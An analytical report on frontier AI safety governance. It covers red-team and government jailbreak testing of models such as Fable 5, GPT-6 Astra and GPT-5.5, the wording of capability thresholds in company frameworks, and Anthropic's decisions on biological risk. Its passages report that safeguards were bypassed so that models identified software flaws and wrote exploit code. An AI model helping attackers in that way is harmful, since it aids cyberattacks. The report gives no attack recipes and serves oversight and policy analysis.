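Anthropic later wrote that government, private and internal teams had tested the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" without finding a universal jailbreak. This total combines very different kinds of work, and an hour of the public bounty is weaker evidence than an hour of AISI's testing. The bounty's 100,000 attempts took an average of 36 seconds each, and its participants attacked a different model. They could not rewind a conversation after a block, and without direct programming access they could not run highly automated attacks.

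Even so, the tests support a comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards. The safeguards had clearly improved, but the summary leaves unclear how much work it would take to defeat them.

### Three days after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until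 July.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. All the models it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code, so an attacker would have gained little. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company also disputed a separate jailbreak claim made shortly after the launch. Anthropic has an interest in low severity ratings, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, and outsiders could repeat it. The government and the company had no agreed scale for deciding how much the finding mattered.

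Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would work if an attacker changed that technique. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The safeguards on the model since July therefore differ from those in the June system card, and readers of the original summary need to know which version it covers.

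### Astra: jailbreaks found, then fixed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives less detail about red-teaming results. An internal team searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI added mitigations and says it continues to test them.

In the card's overview, OpenAI describes this as part of a "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" and cites that program as evidence that Astra is much more robust than its predecessors. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release, based partly on an internal report that the company has not published in full.

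OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing omits how many new jailbreaks the team found, how serious they were, how long each took to find and which version of the safeguards each one bypassed. It also gives no results from attempts to break the fixes. Because a fix changes the system, earlier tests no longer fully describe it, and later tests matter most. *Path to Astra* shows that a new round of red-teaming was under way when OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient.

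Four private firms also attacked Astra and found no qualifying jailbreaks. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock prohibited behaviour while leaving the model capable enough to do the work. This filter is sensible, since some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task, but the result does not rule out less severe ones. OpenAI does not say here how many hours the firms spent. It says their access included feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. Ordinary users don't get this feedback, so the firms' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is stronger evidence than it would be if they had used ordinary accounts.

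OpenAI reports the computing time for part of its automated testing, an estimated 200,000 hours on the equivalent of Nvidia A100 chips. It doesn't report how many jailbreaks that testing found, so readers can't work out how much computing time each one took.

In the main published result, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak requests about hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* gives only these two figures, while the system card adds a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. According to the card, OpenAI ran the test without its additional production safeguards, so the 91.5% probably understates how well the full system resists attack. But the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage over its predecessor, because attacker programs wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models.

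### A government test that reported the time

AISI also tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. AISI therefore had evidence that earlier safeguards had been broken, but no confirmation that the update fixed the problem in the version the public would use.

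OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as having "our strongest set of safeguards to date". This is compatible with AISI's result, because a company's strongest safeguards to date can still fail in six hours. A regulator deciding whether safeguards are adequate needs to know how quickly they failed as well as how they compare with those of earlier models.

Reporting how long it took to jailbreak a model also lets the public see progress in safeguards. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a short test that finds none is weak evidence that none exists.

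The time needed to break a safeguard is still only a proxy for safety, and it depends on the testers' skill, access and definition of success. AISI's six hours is best read as the time one expert team needed for the first break. An amateur might need far longer, but if someone publishes the technique, the next attacker might need only minutes.

### The developers' reply

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information, mainly the attack methods. OpenAI says its internal safeguards report contains details that could help attackers, and a precise account of a working jailbreak would amount to instructions. AISI's statement on Fable 5 gives the time spent and what the jailbreak did and did not achieve, without explaining how to reproduce it. Developers could usually publish how long testers worked and what access they had, the version tested, the number of jailbreaks at each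 severity level and the results of retesting, perhaps after a delay for problems they have not yet fixed.

They also argue that no single failure decides whether a model is safe. Anthropic combines safety training, classifiers, access controls and later analysis of misuse. It also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the cutoff often produces nothing dangerous. This provides a safety margin that a bare threshold lacks. OpenAI adds that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help, so one bad answer matters less than it seems.

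The strength of layered defences depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose two layers each stop 95% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.25% of attacks pass both, but if every attack that beats one also beats the other, 5% get through. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap by training its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers. Red-teaming the complete system is the best way to test whether this works. A universal jailbreak also weakens the argument about repeated help, because the attacker can reuse it across requests.

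These tests mostly leave out some layers of safeguards. Companies can suspend suspicious accounts, but authorised red-teamers presumably keep theirs, so a test may make an attack look easier than it would be for a criminal. But criminals can spread their work across several accounts, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model. A jailbreak that took six hours against the filters alone could take much longer against the whole system, or hardly any longer. A regulator can judge which only if the developer reports which safeguards the testers faced.

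## How company frameworks word their capability levels and risk tiers

OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical" for cyber capability, a level that OpenAI defined. When a company sets its own thresholds and judges its own results, how strictly its safety framework binds it depends on how much room the wording of the levels leaves for interpreting those results.

### One cyber threshold at three companies

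Hacking skill is the easiest capability to compare, because nearly every large developer has a threshold for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that most of these thresholds describe either a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or one that carries out a whole attack without human help.

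The table compares the High level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the single cyber level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the first of Meta's three cyber outcomes, as the Forum listed it in February 2026.

| Company | What the model must do | Words a test could decide | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | automating, end-to-end | reasonably hardened, operationally relevant |
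| Google | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | uplift | sufficient, high impact, severe |
| Meta | Break into a company-sized network protected by best practice, from start to finish and without help | automated, end-to-end, fully patched | best-practice, corporate-scale |

A tester could build most of Meta's test from its wording, which describes a model breaking into a company's network without human help when every update is installed and every user has a second login step. OpenAI's wording is also partly testable, because a tester can check whether a person stepped in during the attack. But "automating" still needs a success rate. If a model completes one attack in 50, a company could reasonably say that it has or hasn't automated the attack.

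Google's wording is much harder to test. An experiment could measure uplift by giving the same hacking task to people with and without the model, but whether that uplift is "sufficient" depends on how much extra harm Google is willing to accept. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Meta's framework defines catastrophic outcomes fairly precisely, but its release decisions can still depend on a vague word, "significant". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta releases models at its moderate level, withholds them at the high level and stops development at the critical level. A model is at the high level if it gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario but could not uniquely bring it about. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that "significant" leaves developers to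 use their own judgement and makes companies hard to compare. It also finds little agreement on what counts as best-practice security.

Uplift also has to be measured against a baseline. Google uses a world without generative AI. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, and that baseline rises over time. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, Amazon could conclude that its own model adds nothing, even if both are dangerous. Amazon is clearer than most companies about who receives the help (someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking), so a tester would at least know whom to recruit. The companies generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although the Forum thinks such attackers may be able to do the most harm.

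Even a single company can define the same level differently from one document to the next. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as including models that can "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, the equivalent tier refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A model that greatly helps a skilled attacker but can't work alone fits the post's description more easily than the other two. The difference matters because a High rating in cybersecurity triggers security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against the model acting on its own. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that no other category in the 2025 text triggers that last set of safeguards.

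### From a test result to a level

Neither OpenAI nor Google assigns a capability level directly from a test score. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. A group of company leaders reviews the results, can ask for deeper investigation such as expert red-teaming, and makes a recommendation based on "holistic judgment". OpenAI's leadership then decides.

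Google sets "alert thresholds", which should flag a model early enough to leave a safety buffer before it reaches a capability level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to that level. If the model is still far away and its risks remain acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold.

Moving an alert threshold can be the right decision, because an alert that goes off too early is of little use to the company. But neither framework includes the scores, so an outsider can't tell whether a company moved the threshold because it was badly placed or because a model would have triggered it.

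*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, describes how a company could rely more on a formula to assign capability levels. The method starts with tasks sorted into difficulty levels. Testers run each task several times, since models are inconsistent, and calculate the success rate at each level. As difficulty increases, the success rate usually starts near 100%, falls across the middle levels and ends near zero. The testers choose a threshold in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate drops below that threshold.

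Suppose two models produce these results (the figures are invented):

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 80% | 35% | 12% | 2% |
| Model B | 90% | 45% | 30% | 25% | 8% |

With straight lines between the points, A's curve crosses 10% at a difficulty of about 4.2 and B's at about 4.9, so B is the more capable model at a 10% cut-off. A 50% cut-off reverses the order, with A at 2.7 and B at 1.9, because A is more dependable on ordinary tasks while B succeeds more often on hard ones.

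The right cut-off depends on whether the victim notices failed attempts. An intruder who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, which favours a low cut-off, while an attack that alerts the victim on the first failure calls for a higher one.

Chance can also affect A's level. If A's 12% at level 4 came from six successes in 50 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 24%, and a true rate below 10% would put A below level 4.

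The last step connects levels to risks. An attack usually has several possible routes, and each route requires a minimum level in several skills. One route into a company's network might require level 3 in both phishing and moving from one machine to the next. Another might replace the phishing requirement with level 4 in exploiting software flaws. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement of at least one route. A model with level 5 in phishing and level 1 in everything else doesn't meet all the requirements of either route.

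Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but says decision-makers often need the number anyway. The method's larger gap is that it leaves defining the routes and their minimum levels to separate work. It can make "automating" measurable, but somebody still has to decide which difficulty level corresponds to a "reasonably hardened" target.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

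The broadest evidence on wording comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the published frameworks of 12 developers, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to smaller firms such as Cohere and Magic. Its 65 weighted criteria are based on established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

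Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A company scored 0% if it never mentioned the criterion, 10% if it only acknowledged it, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. Saying it "will" do something earned a company a higher score than saying it "may".

The median overall score was 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, was 17%, and scores ranged from 5% for Cohere to 28% for OpenAI. On this scale, a typical developer's text falls between a bare acknowledgement and a partial treatment.

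The frameworks rarely gave numbers, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. One exception is OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

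The frameworks contained almost no measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, and no company scored above 10% on them. None had committed, for instance, to keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%. This omission is probably more serious than vague capability levels. In a framework, a company promises to apply protections of a certain strength if a model reaches a certain capability level. If the strength is undefined, the company can admit that its model has reached the level and still decide for itself how strong the protections must be. Google, for example, accepts the risk of releasing such a model if it judges that its mitigations have reduced the risk "to an acceptable level", which is a nearly circular criterion.

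A good numerical threshold would be hard to write, though, because a company could meet a 1% target by testing only outdated jailbreaks. A useful threshold would also have to specify the attackers' skill, time and access.

### What a low score cannot show

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge the limits of doing so. A company may do more than it writes down or less than it promises. The criteria mostly check whether a commitment exists, so a company that set a precise threshold far too high could still score well.

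A company can also apply vague wording strictly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. When it confirmed the classification in September, the expert tests that it described involved a browser and an operating system. A company trying to avoid the classification could have argued that two systems do not meet the definition of Critical, which refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems.

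xAI's record points the other way. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber capability. The final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. Precise wording is only useful if the company keeps it after a model has crossed the line.

The scores are less precise than they look as percentages. One researcher scored each criterion and two others then reviewed the results, which helps consistency but doesn't show how much independent readers would disagree. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Rankings also depend on what the rater counts. Meta beat Google DeepMind here, 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a website that looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

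Several of the texts have also changed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked" levels in an April 2026 update to its announcement. These levels are for significant risks that fall short of severe ones, and Google has none for cyber yet. The scores are therefore better evidence of how developers tend to write than of any one company's current policy. The Future of Life Institute likewise described Google's misuse thresholds as qualitative in its November 2025 comparison of frameworks.

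### How private wording gains legal force

Developers wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, but legislators now build on them. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do and to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the signatory's model has reached. Signatories must include a safety margin appropriate to the risk. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin or require the tiers to be defined numerically.

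Signatories must also forecast when they will reach the next tier. METR (2025), which offers companies an adaptable template based mainly on the Code, has a separate section for these timelines. Forecasts give the AI Office advance notice and can be checked later. If a provider expects to reach a tier in two years and gets there in six months, officials have reason to doubt its other estimates. But where the tier depends on a word like "substantial", the provider also decides when it has reached that tier.

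OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the Code and California's law. OpenAI calls its three cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" but defines them in words. OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks every signatory must assess, because it considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document is a public summary of a fuller framework, so the version for regulators may include some of the missing detail.

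As a safety margin, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model had. How cautious this rule is depends on what counts as ruling something out. In the earlier example of a 100-question test with a danger line at 55, a company that wants the chance of a true rate above the line to be under 5% would have to act on any score of 47 or more, and one that wants it under 1% would have to act on any score of 44 or more. A regulator could ask for that percentage without taking over any other part of the decision.

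California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it explained that developers must keep the commitments in their frameworks or face financial penalties. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

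This kind of law makes a company's own wording legally binding, which gives the company a reason to choose wording that is hard to violate. Google's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI progress "substantially accelerating". Google dropped the figure in 2025, and the current version refers only to "historical rates". If progress ran at 2.3 times the earlier pace, an outsider could have held Google to the old wording, but under the new wording Google can argue about what "substantially" means. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies may make such changes because they have learned something, but that outsiders can't tell without a published explanation. Google made this change before SB 53 took effect, so it can't have been avoiding a fine already in force, but the law now encourages changes like it.

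Companies can also separate what they promise from what the law enforces. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as voluntary. OpenAI also has two documents, with the *Preparedness Framework* covering practices that go beyond legal requirements. The legal document can be the stricter one. OpenAI's sets the threshold for serious harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of casualties in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the top cyber tier has almost the same wording in both, which suggests that OpenAI did not derive the tier from either threshold for harm.

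### Who should draw the line

The case for letting developers write the tiers is that they can describe the danger directly. A tier worded as "Finds unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help" is much closer to what a regulator fears than a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Developers also see the evidence first and can revise a tier within weeks, while a legislature may need years. The Frontier Model Forum also considers capability a better proxy for risk than compute, though it would keep compute as a first filter.

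One objection is that the regulated company sets the threshold, tests its own models against it and can change it. Competition makes this worse, because if every company judges its safeguards against its rivals', one company's lower standard can lead the others to lower theirs. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google considers rivals' protections when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, with fewer conditions. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Forum responds that a fixed standard would penalise careful companies while careless ones carried on.

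The scores help to separate vagueness that companies choose from vagueness they can't yet avoid. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, where the median is 17%. Most companies have not adopted the good wording that already exists on who decides, who audits and who can object. They have little good wording on thresholds to copy, so a legislator who demanded precise numbers now would probably get arbitrary ones.

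That favours letting developers define the tiers for now but giving them less control over the process. Some companies already accept parts of this. G42 has committed to annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require outside evaluators and hold developers accountable for testing their most capable models. But none of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.

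A regulator could also require each developer to file, before testing starts, the results that would place the model in the next tier. OpenAI already chooses its indicative thresholds in advance and Google defines its alert thresholds, so filing them would take little extra work. Publishing the thresholds might help a developer or a model deliberately score just below them, but filing them confidentially would avoid most of that risk. The developer could still overrule a threshold because of expert judgement or a flaw in the test, but it would have to explain why to a regulator that had seen the original.

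## Decisions on biological risk when tests cannot settle the matter

A developer that sets its trigger scores before testing still has to decide what to do when a result falls between them. Anthropic faced that decision in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added classifiers that block dangerous exchanges about weapons, and security meant to stop sophisticated criminals. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make an affirmative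 case that a model was sufficiently far from such a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it had to apply the stronger safeguards.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

In its system card for the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and passing it requires reliable success on tasks that would be alarming in themselves. Rule-in tests usually involve trials with people, which are slow and difficult, so Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests.

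Anthropic tied its decision most directly to the result of an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% ± 13% to the internet group, 42% ± 11% to a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% to the Opus 4 group. Anthropic reports these as an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All the plans contained critical failures.

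Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable, and one of 5 or more (or a gain of 80 percentage points) as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which is within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the threshold. In effect, Anthropic applied a safety margin without stating its size.

Anthropic does not define the plus-or-minus figures where it reports them. The uplift has an interval of roughly 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% intervals, or roughly 1.7 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations among about nine people. Both ranges include 2.8, so some margin was clearly needed.

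Neither includes 5, but the trial could hardly have produced a 5. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score of 100% would have meant an uplift of 4 and a gain of 75 points, short of both upper figures. The trial could clear a model, but no score in the Opus 4 group could have shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
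|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the bar |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four |

Both virology figures are based on the model's best of five attempts. The questions with images were no longer useful, because the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also passed that threshold and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considers the grading unreliable.

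Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests put the model below the threshold. The company had prepared the safeguards in advance because it expected a model to need them soon.

Anthropic made the opposite decision for Sonnet 4, releasing it under ASL-2. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, in the same undecided zone as Opus 4's 72%. The uplift trial and the expert red-teaming both supported the decision, so it was probably reasonable. But the published thresholds don't specify how weak the other evidence of risk must be for a model in the undecided zone to count as safe.

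### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The ability to write a plan is a poor proxy for the ability to carry it out. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from a text. Anthropic said it was unsure how much this mattered. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, using a randomised trial run by the research organisation Active Site.

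The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic (including Opus 4), Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that represent the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

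Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

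The partial results favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

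The top of that interval happens to fall just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the two numbers measure different things. The 1.42 is for one task, while Anthropic's limit concerns a whole route to a weapon. If a route took three such tasks and the gains multiplied, 1.42 per task would come to about 2.9. (The same statistical model gives 1.32 for the trial's own three-task sequence, so the gains may not multiply.)

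Tests on a screen show a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology benchmarks, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold, which is still far larger than any effect measured in the laboratory.

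Part of the gap may come from how the participants used the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

In a paper for the research institute RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One result of the trial supports them. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet.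 The low success rates in cloning and virus production count against their argument.

### Newer models arrive first

The trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, nine months after the decision on Opus 4. By then Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an account by someone who helped run the trial, reports that four frontier models launched while it was under way. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before.

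A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial's $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on each model in between. Testing several models in one trial would add little to the cost.

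The proposal would help most if it showed how screen scores relate to laboratory success, because a company could then apply that relationship to a model that no trial had covered. One trial gives only one imprecise data point for estimating the relationship. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial produces worrying results, which isn't possible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

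### Similar wording elsewhere

Other developers have also acted without proof. OpenAI had reversed an earlier assessment of biological risk by April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say that their most powerful models *might* have dangerous biological capabilities and that they have responded with safeguards. Their cautious wording is nearly the same, but they give outsiders very different grounds for trusting their safeguards. The post rates the published evidence as decent for Anthropic and OpenAI and almost absent for Google DeepMind.

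The closest parallel to the Opus 4 decision is OpenAI's decision to treat Astra's hacking skills as possibly Critical before it could confirm the level. The uncertainty lasted only weeks because expert testers could watch Astra attack real software. There is no equally quick and safe way to confirm a model's biological risk.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic (2026) gave its own account of the problem in February, when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy. It had expected that when one of its models crossed a threshold, it would apply safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act too.

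In practice, Anthropic's models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", which sounds like Active Site's although Anthropic doesn't name it, and found those results ambiguous too. The company acted cautiously itself, but it says its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

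The rule from the earlier example of a test with a line at 55 helps explain why. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a company should apply safeguards whenever the chance that the model is over the line is above 10%. A government considering a rule for every developer might think a false alarm would be four times as bad as it is for the company, because the rule would bind firms that haven't built the safeguards yet. Its threshold would then be 4/13, or about 31%. At a chance of 20%, only the company would act, even though both used the same reasoning.

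A government whose rule covers every developer also prevents more harm, which brings its trigger back down. Uncertainty can therefore justify a general rule, and Anthropic may have conceded too much by treating its case as weak. But the argument requires an estimate of the probability, and "we could not rule it out" is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 60% chance.

### What version 3.0 changed

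Under the old policy, Anthropic said it would apply its safeguards whatever its rivals did. It now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, it plans to extend similar protections to more uses of its models. Its recommendation to the industry is more demanding and would probably require security good enough to stop theft by states, a standard Anthropic does not promise to meet alone.

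The new text also drops the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI that gives their personal views, Williams and Freund point out that the promise was never unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can also pause whenever it thinks it should.

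Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of fixed lists of safeguards for future levels. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models pose the same one. This format suits ambiguous evidence better than a threshold does, because a report can describe a risk as uncertain without classifying the model as above or below a set level.

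Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the changes but became more positive after studying them. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They also value the coverage of internal models. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only for significantly redacted reports on extremely capable models.

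### When crossing a threshold is expensive

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Stricter consequences strengthen that incentive, at least while the company judges its own tests.

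The Opus 4 decision is weak evidence that a company can resist it, because caution was fairly easy in May 2025. Anthropic had already built the ASL-3 safeguards, and it later described their cost as reasonable. At the higher levels, Anthropic would have needed protection against the most capable states, which RAND considers "currently not possible".

Version 3.0 reduces the developer's incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed the threshold by weakening the consequences of doing so, but this also makes the declaration less useful. Williams and Freund observe that a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk and defends the release anyway would get less attention than a pause. A regulator could keep the strong consequence and remove the incentive by having someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

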